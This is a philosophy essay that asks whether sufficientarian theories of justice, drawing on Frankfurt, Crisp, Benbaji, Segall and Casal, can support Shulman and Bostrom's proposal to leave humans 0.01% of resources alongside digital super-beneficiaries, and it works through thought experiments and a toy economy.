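# Sufficientarianism and a small human share of resources beside digital minds

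## The proposed split and what sufficientarians claim

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in political philosophy on which justice gives special importance to everyone having enough of some good, such as money, well-being or opportunity. Philosophers developed it for human societies, with poverty, healthcare and schooling in mind. It also seems a natural basis for deciding how humans should share resources with minds that run on computers, if such minds come to exist and can benefit from resources far more than humans can. One possible split would leave humans with one ten-thousandth of the resources.

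### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter for its own sake. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from a unit of resources than a human does. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick used the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom treat it as something engineers might build and list nine ways this could happen.

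Several routes depend on digital minds needing fewer resources than humans. A digital mind needs no house and catches no diseases. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Hardware that runs a mind a thousand times faster would also give it a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could reduce the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, or give a mind preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom don't need every route to work. They think it is a robust conclusion that at least one will, once technology is mature, on most popular theories of well-being.

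The first route on their list, the rapid copying of software, is an odd fit. Copying could soon make digital minds outnumber humans, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that large numbers don't make anybody a super-beneficiary, which is an individual who is very good at turning resources into its own well-being. A utilitarian who adds up well-being can ignore the difference between a billion ordinary digital minds and a single vast one, but a sufficientarian can't, because each mind has its own claim to enough.

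### The three policies

If super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity die out, unless humans remained useful. Most moral views don't go that far, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles still cause problems for humans. Suppose a state pays the same basic income to every human and every digital mind. As the digital minds multiply, the finite budget is split among more recipients, and the stipend falls below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit is no better for humans, since the money that gives a human one more day of life might give a digital mind a year.

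Their way out is to look for a division that scores well by both standards. They compare three:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Policy (C) is the split. They say it is about 99.99% as good as (B) by a total utilitarian standard, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, and may be more than 90% as desirable as (A) from an ordinary human perspective.

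These two estimates need opposite assumptions about how resources turn into value. The utilitarian estimate follows if well-being grows in proportion to resources, since giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources then loses a ten-thousandth of the well-being. The human estimate requires that people get nearly all the good they could ever get from resources out of the first ten-thousandth. Shulman and Bostrom support it by assuming that digital minds would bring wealth many orders of magnitude beyond present totals, so that even 0.01% would be an enormous fortune.

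Wealth alone doesn't get to 90%, though. Suppose the value of resources to humans grows with their logarithm, a common assumption in economics, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Moving from (A) to (C) removes four tenfold steps. If the whole contains N steps, counted from the point where resources are just barely worth having, then (C) is (N − 4)/N as good as (A), which reaches 90% only when N is 40. That would mean wealth of 10 to the power of 40 times the starting point, which is a lot even for an astronomical future. The 90% estimate is much easier to reach if human benefit levels off, so that past some point more resources add little or nothing to a human life. Such a point closely resembles a threshold of enough, which is the main reason to suspect that the proposal relies in some way on sufficientarianism.

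### An argument from compromise

Shulman and Bostrom's own argument does not depend on anybody having enough. They favour making (C) more likely, at the expense of both (A) and (B), as a hedge against moral error, as a fair reflection of the plurality of moral views, for game-theoretic reasons (roughly, what the parties could do to each other without a deal), and as realpolitik. They describe protected human privileges as a wise practical compromise that may or may not be best at the level of fundamental moral theory. They come closest to sufficientarianism in an analogy with minorities that are expensive to support, among whom they count the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The sufficientarian foundation is therefore a reconstruction and has to be assessed on its own merits.

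*Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how little moral content the bargain needs. If a machine that wants only paperclips takes the place of the super-beneficiaries, the same split turns 99.99% of everything into paperclips and leaves humans 0.01%. This also does very well by the standards of both parties, and the post's author calls it a great deal. For a sufficientarian the two cases are very different, because digital minds, unlike paperclips, can have too little. Anyone who defends the split on sufficientarian grounds therefore has to explain how the 99.99% reaches the minds inside it, which a negotiator could leave to the other side.

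Even if the compromise works without such a foundation, one reason to want one is durability. Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards. Hedging and bargaining provide reasons to compromise in advance, while nobody knows which moral view is right or who will end up with the power. Those reasons could lapse once the digital minds are many and strong. A principle that every being should have enough wouldn't lapse in the same way, though the strong might not honour it.

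### Three minimal levels for humans

The two authors returned to the subject, with their names in the other order: Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeated the three policies and added some minimums. The document is a long list of claims which they offer very tentatively and decline to endorse officially. (A reply under the LessWrong post, written in the voice of one of the authors, calls it a working outline left over from an abandoned book.) All of humanity, they propose, should have a significant slice of the gains in a good outcome, and they name three levels for which the case is "plausible but decreasingly strong":

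1. Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing in "posthuman" directions.
2. Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
3. Incumbent humanity controls a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with broad distribution among people.

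Only the fantastically good life has the form of a sufficientarian threshold, because it specifies how well a life should go and leaves open what resources that takes. The quadrillionth is a flat share per person, regardless of need. For eight billion people it adds up to less than a thousandth of one percent, which is well within the human share under the split. The 10% is a thousand times what policy (C) gives humans, so anyone who insists on it must reject the split.

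Bostrom and Shulman think the case for the 10% is the weakest of the three and the case for the good life the strongest, which gives the reconstruction some support. But "fantastically good" is a very high threshold. Sufficientarians who write about social policy usually take "enough" to mean things like basic needs, basic freedoms and decent schools. Someone who thinks justice requires no more than that could accept a human share too small to buy a fantastically good life.

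### What sufficientarians hold

Sufficientarians want each of us to have enough. The threshold is the level of resources, well-being or capability at which a being counts as having enough. Gosseries (2011), in the encyclopedia article *Sufficientarianism*, contrasts this view with egalitarianism, which objects to inequality as such, and with the view that the worst-off should be made as well off as possible. Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its classic statement in 1987, when he argued that if everyone had enough money, it would be of no moral consequence that some had more.

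Frankfurt's claim contains two ideas, and philosophers now usually follow Paula Casal's article of 2007 in separating them. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, sets out the standard vocabulary:

- The positive thesis is the claim that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. On its own it is a mild commitment, and plenty of egalitarians also want a floor under everyone.
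- The negative thesis is the claim that no further distributive principle applies once everyone has reached the threshold.
- The shift thesis is the claim that reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but do not vanish above it. It comes from Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, who hoped to keep what is right in the view while escaping the main objections to it.

A sufficientarian is usually defined as someone who accepts the positive thesis and either the negative or the shift thesis. If every human and every digital mind has enough, someone who holds the negative thesis would object to neither a 99.99% to 0.01% split nor an even one. Someone who holds the shift thesis would need to know how the reasons for giving people more change once they have enough.

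Sufficientarians also disagree about how strong the priority of reaching the threshold should be. Under lexical priority, no gain above the threshold, however large, outweighs a gain below it, whereas under weighted priority a large enough gain above the threshold can. Among humans the two views often recommend the same thing, because people who already have enough stand to gain only modestly. Super-beneficiaries, by definition, gain enormously per unit of resources, so under weighted priority their gains above the threshold might outweigh those of humans below it. Lexical priority would still protect those humans, but it would also protect any digital mind below the threshold.

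"Giving priority to the threshold" can mean helping those below it or getting as many as possible over it. Some sufficientarians accept a headcount rule, under which the best distribution is the one where the largest number of individuals have enough. Timmer gives the example of a dying patient whom nobody can bring up to the threshold. A follower of the rule might choose to benefit someone already well above the threshold rather than give the patient one more minute of life.

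### Enough of what?

Frankfurt wrote about money, but other sufficientarians set the threshold in well-being or in capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and to be. These measures mostly agree when we compare humans with each other, though a disabled person may need more money than a neighbour to live equally well. They don't correspond at all when we compare humans with digital minds.

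The threshold could be a fixed amount of resources, the same for everyone. If it is set at what a human needs, every digital mind in the energy example above is entitled to 120 times its upkeep. If it is set at what a digital mind needs, the humans starve, as they did under the equal stipend.

A threshold in well-being avoids this by allowing unequal bundles, so each being gets whatever it needs to reach it. But the resources that lift one human over the threshold could have lifted a great many digital minds. This version also needs a common scale for the well-being of very different minds. Timmer argues that every sufficientarian is committed to a "continuum", on which having enough and having too little are amounts of the same good. It is an open question whether a human's well-being and a digital mind's belong on one continuum.

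Capabilities look more promising for comparing different kinds of life, but the usual list (nourishment, shelter, moving about freely) suits beings with bodies and would need rewriting for digital minds. That may be possible, since Shulman and Bostrom expect that virtual reality could supply close analogues of love, knowledge, friendship and achievement.

Measuring consumption instead of well-being doesn't avoid the problem. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), a paper in economic theory, bases a version of sufficientarianism on directly observable consumption. It starts with a society where everyone has the same consumption and assumes that they are all equally well off. If changing Alice's consumption then makes the society strictly worse, Alice must have fallen behind, and the sufficientarian judgment is that no change to anyone else's consumption can improve the result. The starting assumption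 is sensible for a group of broadly similar humans, but it is false for a human and a digital mind with identical rations of bread and electricity.

So dividing resources by percentage doesn't settle who has enough. A defender of the split also can't just set a high threshold for humans and a low one for machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They add that equal status needn't mean identical treatment. On that basis, it is easy to justify different amounts of resources but harder to justify different standards for how good a life must be, at least for digital minds that closely resemble ours.

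### How likely are super-beneficiaries, and how soon?

The proposed split is a practical question only if digital minds might exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. The median respondent thought such minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely to exist at some point. The median probabilities that they would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

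Respondents expected fast growth after that. Caviola and Saad asked them to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median estimate was five years until digital minds together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans, and ten years until they match that of a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, which raises the mean for a trillion to about 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

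The same respondents were sceptical about super-beneficiaries. They estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0%, the median 7.5% and the mean 23.1%. Doubters saw technical barriers and little commercial reason to build such minds, and some suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" has no clear meaning. Reasons for expecting a larger share included faster hardware, the lack of any known ceiling, and the chance that committed utilitarians would build such minds on purpose. Some respondents also thought super-beneficiaries would hold either almost none of the welfare or nearly all of it, in which case a share near the 7.5% median is unlikely.

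These numbers are less relevant to the split than they seem. Caviola and Saad identified super-beneficiaries by their capacity for welfare, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define them by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. A digital mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that needs a hundredth of the resources of a human life meets Shulman and Bostrom's definition, but the survey question leaves it out. A mind with 2,000 times the capacity that needs 5,000 times the resources would be covered by the survey question but not by their definition. The scepticism is about minds with very large capacities appearing within a decade. Huge numbers of roughly human-sized minds that each need few resources are compatible with the growth that the median respondent expected. They are also the harder case for a sufficientarian, because each has its own claim to enough.

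Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Other surveys give a mixed picture. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, with median estimates of 25–30% for AI subjective experience by 2034, between the smaller survey's figures for 2030 and 2040. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's 2026 survey, which was mainly about consciousness in infants, also asked which groups have some conscious members. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents selected future AI systems and 6% selected current ones. The 39% doesn't contradict the 73%, because it is a share of respondents rather than a probability and the question had no option for the undecided, but it does suggest that enthusiasm depends on who is asked.

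Nobody has a settled way to count digital minds. Caviola and Saad considered giving respondents a rule for telling one digital mind from two, but dropped the idea because they couldn't find a suitable rule and judged that most answers wouldn't depend on it. The count matters to a sufficientarian, because if one AI system holds a million conversations at once, there may be one claim to enough or a million. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the number of individuals as its main measure, and also allows for digital minds that have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. Whether such a mind can have too little depends on which good the threshold is set in.

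Whether sufficientarianism can support the split then comes down to four questions:

1. Do sufficientarian principles favour the split, or do they merely permit it along with many other divisions, once digital minds also have a claim to enough?
2. Where does the threshold for a good human life lie? Freedom from deprivation, reasonable contentment and a fantastically good life are very different targets.
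3. Does the threshold rise as wealth and technology open up new possibilities? If it rose by 1% for every 1% rise in income, humans would need the same share of resources however rich the world became.
4. What should happen to everything above the threshold, which in a world as rich as Shulman and Bostrom imagine is nearly everything there is?

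## Thought experiments on whether having enough is what matters

The arguments for the positive thesis rest mostly on invented cases. A philosopher describes a few people and something to share among them, then asks which theory best explains the choice most readers would make. The people in these cases are nearly always human, so applying the cases to a world shared with digital minds takes some extra work.

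### Ten patients and forty units of medicine

The best-known case comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to live, but only forty units are available. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, everyone dies, whereas unequal shares can save eight people. Frankfurt thought it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equality in this case. For cases of scarcity, he proposed the headcount rule, under which as many people as possible should have enough.

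The example depends on what Frankfurt called a utility threshold, a point at which one more unit brings a sudden jump in benefit. The first four units do nothing for a patient, and the fifth saves their life. With forty-one units, eight of the ten patients could receive five each, leaving one unit over. Frankfurt denied that this unit must go to one of the two dying patients, since it can't help them. He concluded that it may be acceptable for some people to have more than enough while others have too little.

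The equal stipend that Shulman and Bostrom reject starves humans in a similar way. So the medicine case is a good argument against equal stipends, but it doesn't favour humans as such. Suppose two of the ten patients are digital minds that need half a unit each. Forty units are exactly enough to save all eight humans. A follower of the headcount rule will instead save both digital minds and seven humans, and let the eighth human die with four units unused.

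The split also assumes enough wealth to end this kind of scarcity. Nobody would then die because shares were equal, so the medicine case gives no reason to prefer unequal shares.

Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, argues that Frankfurt's rule gives the wrong answer even in his own example. Frankfurt used "enough" to mean, roughly, enough that a person can reasonably be content, not just enough to survive. Chung therefore gives each patient a second threshold, for contentment, of between six and twelve units. To make as many patients as possible content, the six with the lowest contentment thresholds must get 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 units. This uses up all forty units, and the other four patients die. Five units each would have saved eight patients, so two more people die than if the units had been used to save as many as possible.

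Frankfurt partly recognized this when he wrote that his rule is especially compelling when having enough coincides with avoiding a catastrophe, as it does for the patients. That coincidence seems to explain most of the example's appeal. A reader who agrees that eight people should live has accepted only a guarantee of survival, which is far less than the fantastically good life that Bostrom and Shulman have in mind for humans.

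Chung considers two repairs. One, from the philosopher Robert Huseby, sets a survival threshold as well as a contentment threshold, and gives strong priority to people below the survival threshold. This saves eight, but Chung objects that it wastes resources. Suppose one person is content with seven units, another has none and needs five to live, and there is one unit to spare. Under Huseby's rule, the spare unit goes to the dying person, who dies anyway. The objection is weak, because a sufficientarian can give priority to *benefits* below the threshold, and the spare unit doesn't benefit the dying person.

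The other repair is to follow Frankfurt's rule unless doing so violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject, such as that no more people should die than necessary. Chung points out that an egalitarian can add the same exception and save the same eight people. This objection is stronger because, if both sides can add the exception, the medicine case shows that survival matters a great deal but no longer favours sufficiency over equality.

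### What bothers people about inequality

Frankfurt also tried to explain why equality seems to matter. He thought that people who object to the gap between terrible poverty and great wealth are really troubled that the poor have too little. His evidence was that hardly anybody minds the gap between the rich and the comfortably off. In his 2015 book *On Inequality*, he wrote that what disturbs us about people much worse off than ourselves is "that they are so poor". *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians* (Rondel 2016) reviews the book at length.

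Frankfurt tested the diagnosis on a case from Thomas Nagel. A family has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. In the city the disabled child would get medical care and schooling that the suburbs can't provide, but the healthy child would find life disagreeable. In the suburbs the healthy child would thrive. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child has more to gain from the suburbs than the disabled child has from the city, where the disabled child would be "only less miserable". He still thought there was an egalitarian case for the city, because the worse-off child's needs are more urgent. Frankfurt agreed that those needs are urgent, but he argued that this is because the disabled child's condition is bad in absolute terms, and would be just as bad if there were no healthy sibling.

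This is the classic case that most resembles a world with super-beneficiaries, because the better-off party also gains more. If the family should move to the city, then helping a suffering human can matter more than giving a larger benefit to a flourishing digital mind, and the same holds if the digital mind is suffering and the human is contented. The case does not show what to do when both children are doing well, which is the situation the split is supposed to bring about.

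Under Frankfurt's own headcount rule, however, the family should choose the suburbs. Chung counts one content child in the suburbs and none in the city, where the healthy child becomes unhappy and the disabled child remains miserable. Chung then supposes that the healthy child would stay content in the city. The count is now one in both places, and Frankfurt's remarks about the spare unit suggest that an improvement too small to make the disabled child content has no special claim.

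To justify the family's move to the city, a sufficientarian has to care about improvements that fall short of the threshold, and care more about them the worse off a person is. Chung thinks the view then virtually collapses into prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. "Collapses" seems too strong, since a sufficientarian can give priority to the worse off only below the threshold. But it does follow that Frankfurt's rule can't explain the judgment he wanted it to explain.

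Rondel notes that nearly all egalitarians accept the positive thesis. They can reply more generally that the medicine and family cases show that absolute need matters but leave open whether inequality does too. To show that inequality doesn't matter, Frankfurt needs a case in which everyone has enough.

Rondel considers such a case, a world of only millionaires and billionaires. Equality might still matter there if the billionaires dominated the millionaires or held far more political power. Frankfurt would answer that equality then has value only as a means to something else. That may be a good answer in a debate about what has value in itself, but it doesn't help the humans in the split much. If having 99.99% of resources gave digital minds the power to take the remaining 0.01%, humans would have good reason to object even if equality has no value in itself.

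### Beverly Hills

The case with nobody in need comes from Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). His main target was prioritarianism. Suppose each one-step improvement in a person's well-being carries a moral weight, which falls from 100 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. Ten people are at level 1, and 15,000 people are at level 98. We can relieve the pain of the ten, lifting each to level 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, lifting them to level 99. The weights total 37,750 for the pain relief and 45,000 for the chocolates, so we should give the chocolates. Steeper weights don't solve the problem, because a large enough crowd of well-off people can always outweigh the ten. A crowd of digital minds might number in the trillions, so humans in serious trouble have good reason to want some limit on this kind of addition.

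One way to avoid this result is to give less weight to the number of people who benefit when they are well off. Crisp's Beverly Hills case is meant to show that this also goes wrong. Ten Rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people are at level 90. We can give fine wine to only one group, which will raise each of its members by two levels. Crisp finds it absurd to favour the ten Rich so strongly that the number of Super-rich hardly counts. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour the Rich just because they are worse off, since he thinks priority for the worse off disappears above a certain level.

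To explain where priority stops, Crisp imagines an impartial spectator, a device that moral philosophers have used since Adam Smith. The spectator enters into everyone's position and has the virtue of compassion. Compassion is a response to people who are badly off, so it no longer applies when a being has enough. Crisp's principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for those below that point, and no priority to anyone above it. Below that point, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefit.

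If that is right, a human who has enough can't claim further resources merely because digital minds are much better off. Sufficientarians who defend the split need this conclusion. Crisp adds that among the Rich and the Super-rich, only the amount of well-being matters. On this view, super-beneficiaries would have the first claim to any surplus.

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replied that egalitarians can accept most of this, because any reasonable egalitarian also cares about things besides equality and can agree that benefiting 10,000 people is better overall than benefiting ten. He also suspected that the example misleads people. Crisp's numbers stand for well-being, but "Beverly Hills" and "Super-rich" make readers think of money. They imagine one film star who earns a million dollars a film and another who earns twenty million, assume that both have all they could want,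 and see no reason to favour either. An egalitarian would agree if the two really were equally well off.

Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, concedes that the names were misleading but stands by the case. He asks readers to imagine being a god who can rain down wine on one of two groups, who are the only people in their world. His intuition stays the same, and he believes that most of his audiences shared it. He also responds to Temkin's case of two sisters with excellent lives, one of whom keeps finding $20 bills on her walks. Temkin would hide the next bill under his foot, out of fairness, so that the other sister could find it. Crisp asks what Temkin would do if the only way to keep the bill from the lucky sister were to kick it into a stream. Anyone who thinks the inequality is unfair must see some reason to do that, but Crisp sees none.

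Temkin's suspicion also applies to the split between humans and digital minds, which is usually described in shares of resources. A human's tiny share may not trouble us, because we assume that someone who owns 0.01% of an astronomical fortune can have everything they want. Even if that is true, super-beneficiaries would still gain well-being from the rest. This would create a real and possibly enormous gap in well-being, which a reader who is untroubled by the gap in wealth hasn't yet considered.

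### Benbaji's several thresholds

Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, also thinks thresholds matter, but he rejects Crisp's way of finding them. Most of us would feel for a very well-off person with a severe headache. Crisp calls this mere benevolence and reserves "compassion" for a modified feeling that "tracks" just claims. Benbaji objects that this makes the argument circular. We were supposed to use the spectator's compassion to find the point where justice stops giving priority, but we have to know that point already to decide which of the spectator's feelings are compassion. A prioritarian could equally well describe a spectator whose compassion lasts until a life is perfect. Benbaji's objection looks right, and it means that we can't use the spectator to settle whether a human surrounded by superior minds has enough.

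Benbaji also sees a problem with the height of the threshold. If it is low, it is hard to accept that someone barely above it has no more claim than someone in bliss. A defender can raise it until that seems acceptable, but then absolute priority for those below it becomes implausible. Crisp gives an example in which the threshold is 25 and we can raise either one person from 22 to 24 or everybody in a group from 26 to 100. His principle favours the one person, and he accepts this result. If the threshold is a fantastically good life, a defender of the split who also wants absolute priority would have to say that a modest gain to one human just below it outweighs any gain to any number of digital minds that already have enough.

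Benbaji argues against absolute priority by describing a great artist whose life is already very good. We can give a chocolate to each of a large number of badly off people, or give the whole supply to the artist, who will then paint something like the Sistine Chapel. Benbaji thinks the artist's benefit might outweigh the others' benefits, even if theirs add up to more, because the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who get one. A super-beneficiary is like an artist who produces another Sistine Chapel with every box of chocolates. So if Benbaji is right, super-beneficiaries might have a stronger claim to resources than humans who are still below the threshold. His rule also doesn't protect humans from large numbers of ordinary digital minds. If the energy for a year of one human life would run 120 digital minds for a year, and a year is worth as much to each of them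 as to the human, the benefits are the same size and the rule favors the digital minds because there are more of them.

Benbaji's own version has at least three thresholds. Below the lowest, someone would stop being a person. The next separates pain from its absence, and at the highest, any small extra benefit is a luxury. The more thresholds a person is below, the more a benefit to them matters. Suppose a pill could spare one person a painful experience, which counts as −1, or give another person a pleasure that counts as 10. Benbaji would spare the pain. But if the pill would only raise someone from 0 to 1, that person would have no such priority over the one who would gain the greater pleasure, because the pill would not move them across a threshold.

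On Benbaji's view, how resources should be split depends heavily on how good human lives are. A human who is doing moderately well is still below the luxury line, and so has some priority over digital minds living in luxury. Humans would lose this priority only if their 0.01% share of resources gave them fantastically good lives, which would put them above all three lines. Benbaji's argument also doesn't rule out higher lines that only other kinds of mind could cross.

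### What is the threshold for?

Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, asks why a threshold should make an outcome better. In a case he takes from Paul Weirich, a spoonful of caviar would give the same satisfaction to a wealthy connoisseur and to a hungry homeless person. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person. But the caviar is no better for the homeless person than for the connoisseur, so the extra value of giving it to the homeless person can't be value for the recipient. Segall argues that it can't be value for the giver, for third parties or for society as a whole either. He rules out value for society, for instance, because sufficientarians will accept a lower total of well-being if that gets everybody above the threshold.

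Segall then considers a patient called Bob, with the threshold at 20. One treatment is certain to leave Bob at 21. The other has an even chance of leaving him at 19 or at 30, which averages 24.5. Unless Bob is very averse to risk, the second treatment is better for him. But a sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to benefits below the threshold must choose the first for him. Since that choice doesn't serve Bob's interests, Segall looks for a value that could justify it without depending on anybody's interests, as equality can for egalitarians. He tries virtue, desert, autonomy, priority for the worse off, and fairness. Fairness is the most promising, but the sufficientarian still has to answer the original question of why this particular threshold matters, by explaining why fairness stops applying there.

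Humanity's choice about the split looks a bit like Bob's, but it is easier. Imagine that the alternative is a gamble that leaves humans with either everything or nothing. If the split is worth 90% as much to them as having everything, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the gamble is better only when the chance of winning exceeds 90%. At lower odds, ordinary prudence is reason enough to refuse it, without appealing to a threshold for having enough.

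The caviar case also separates two ideas that are easy to confuse when thinking about the split. The first is that resources benefit humans less and less beyond some point. The second is that benefits above some point are less morally urgent, even when they are just as large. Shulman and Bostrom's 90% figure depends only on the first, which is a claim about human well-being. If that claim is true, a plain utilitarian would also send the surplus to minds that can use it. If it is false, a human with 0.01% might still gain a great deal from more. Only then does a defender of the split need sufficientarianism to argue that these further gains have no special claim, and Segall's question about why they have none becomes pressing.

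Segall's argument is only about how good outcomes are, not about duties of justice. A defender of the split could therefore say that humans and digital minds owe each other enough, whether or not this makes the world better. That position seems safer, but it means giving up Shulman and Bostrom's method of comparing policies by how desirable their results would be.

### A contented human among better-off minds

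Crisp comes close to discussing the split itself when he imagines that the impartial spectator knows of trillions of beings elsewhere in the universe whose lives are far better than the best on Earth. He asks whether the spectator would still think that the Rich in Beverly Hills have enough. He finds this hard to answer, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough "for any being". Rondel calls this a "stunning remark" and thinks the figure arbitrary. He cites Paula Casal's rejoinder that, if eighty years may be more than enough, seventy-something should be enough.

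The exact number of years matters less than the claim that the threshold stays the same when much better lives become possible. The Beverly Hills case can't support that claim. Crisp's illustrative well-being scale stops at 101, the highest level anyone can reach, so the Rich, at 80, are close to the best possible life, and the Super-rich are only ten levels ahead. If digital minds could reach level one million, a human at 80 would have the same life as before but would be far from the top. Some readers will still think 80 is plenty, but the case doesn't help them persuade anyone else, because it involves only a small gap near the top of a fixed scale. At most it shows that a human who has enough has no complaint merely because another human has somewhat more.

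Crisp has one case that compares different kinds of being. A thousand humans in considerable pain are at level 6, and a contented dog is at level 3. If the threshold is 5, his principle implies that we should give the dog better biscuits before we relieve the humans' pain. Crisp is prepared to take this seriously. The spectator might feel compassion for the dog simply because a dog's capacities are so limited, and he mentions a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart pitied his cat for being a cat.

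A spectator who pities contented dogs might also pity contented humans once there are minds with much greater capacities. The threshold for having enough would then rise with the best possible lives, and no human would ever reach it, however well they lived by human standards. If the digital minds had already reached it, Crisp's absolute priority would put any non-trivial improvement to a human life before all further gains to them, and humans could claim far more than the 0.01% the split gives them.

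Crisp also mentions Jeff McMahan's alternative, which compares how well a being is doing with the lives open to it, given its psychological capacities, and with the lives of others in a relevant comparison class. By this measure the contented dog isn't unfortunate, and neither is a human with an excellent human life, provided that the comparison class leaves out digital minds. That would keep the human threshold where the split needs it. But it would also set a much higher standard for a mind with vast capacities, which could be unfortunate at a level of well-being no human will ever reach. The human standard might rise too. Bostrom and Shulman want everyone to have the option of developing in posthuman directions, and anyone who takes it up will gain new capacities and so be compared with better lives.

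## Theories of how to distribute what lies above the threshold

Even if philosophers settled what a human and a digital mind each need to have enough, a rich world would have a surplus left after everyone reached that level, and someone would have to decide who gets it. Some sufficientarians think justice makes no demands about the surplus. Others add a second principle to divide it, and much of the case for a small human share depends on which principle they add.

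### The negative thesis in a toy economy

The negative thesis rules out further principles once everyone has enough, chiefly equality and priority for the worse off. Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, distinguished the negative thesis from the positive one and argued against the negative one. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports her conclusion that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

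A toy economy shows how much the negative thesis leaves open. It has 1,000,000 units of resources, 100 humans who need 1 unit each to have enough, and 5 million digital minds that need 0.1 units each. The digital minds already exist, so nobody has to decide whether to create them. The humans need 100 units in total, or 0.01% of the resources, and the digital minds need 500,000, or 50%. That leaves a surplus of 499,900 units.

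Any human share from 0.01% to 50% therefore leaves everyone with enough. At 0.01%, each human has 1 unit and each digital mind has about 0.2, twice what it needs. At 50%, each human has 5,000 units and each digital mind has 0.1, exactly what it needs. Someone who holds the negative thesis has no reason of distributive justice to prefer any share in this range over another. They can accept the split, which gives humans the smallest share in the range, but they must be equally willing to accept a human share 5,000 times as large.

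They do have to reject some divisions, including one that sounds fair. Equal resources per head would give every individual about 0.2 units, which is double what a digital mind needs and a fifth of what a human needs. All 100 humans would fall below their threshold. A guaranteed floor can thus protect humans better than equality of resources does. (It doesn't protect them better than every kind of equality. An egalitarian who cares about well-being would give humans larger bundles, because their needs are more expensive.)

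### The indifference objection

Critics of the negative thesis complain that it makes sufficientarians indifferent to inequalities that plainly matter. Timmer quotes Casal's example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. A donation then pays for luxuries such as fine food, films and rooms where visitors can stay, and the administrators give them all to a few arbitrarily chosen patients. Casal calls this unfair, although no patient has too little.

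A case like the hospital's can arise in the toy economy. If the humans took the whole surplus, each would have 5,000 times what they need, while 5 million digital minds stayed exactly at their threshold. Anyone who thinks the hospital administrators acted unfairly should also object to this distribution, at least if the well-being of digital minds counts in the same way. This objection is usually made on behalf of those who have less, and here those are the digital minds.

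A related problem is waste. In an example from Shields's book on sufficiency, six people all have enough at level 5. Raising five of them to level 1,000 would be better for those five and worse for nobody, but the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer this. It also gives no reason to prefer the split to destroying the toy economy's surplus, because everyone would still have enough. A defender can regret the waste on grounds of benevolence. But then benevolence is the reason to give the surplus to digital minds, and Shulman and Bostrom value the split largely because it wastes so little of the possible well-being.

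Huseby (2017) notes in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* that the negative thesis becomes more controversial as the threshold gets lower. A defender of the split therefore has a motive to set the threshold high. But if the digital minds are entitled to an equally high one, the resources needed rise quickly. Doubling both thresholds in the toy economy would take 1,000,200 units, 200 more than there are.

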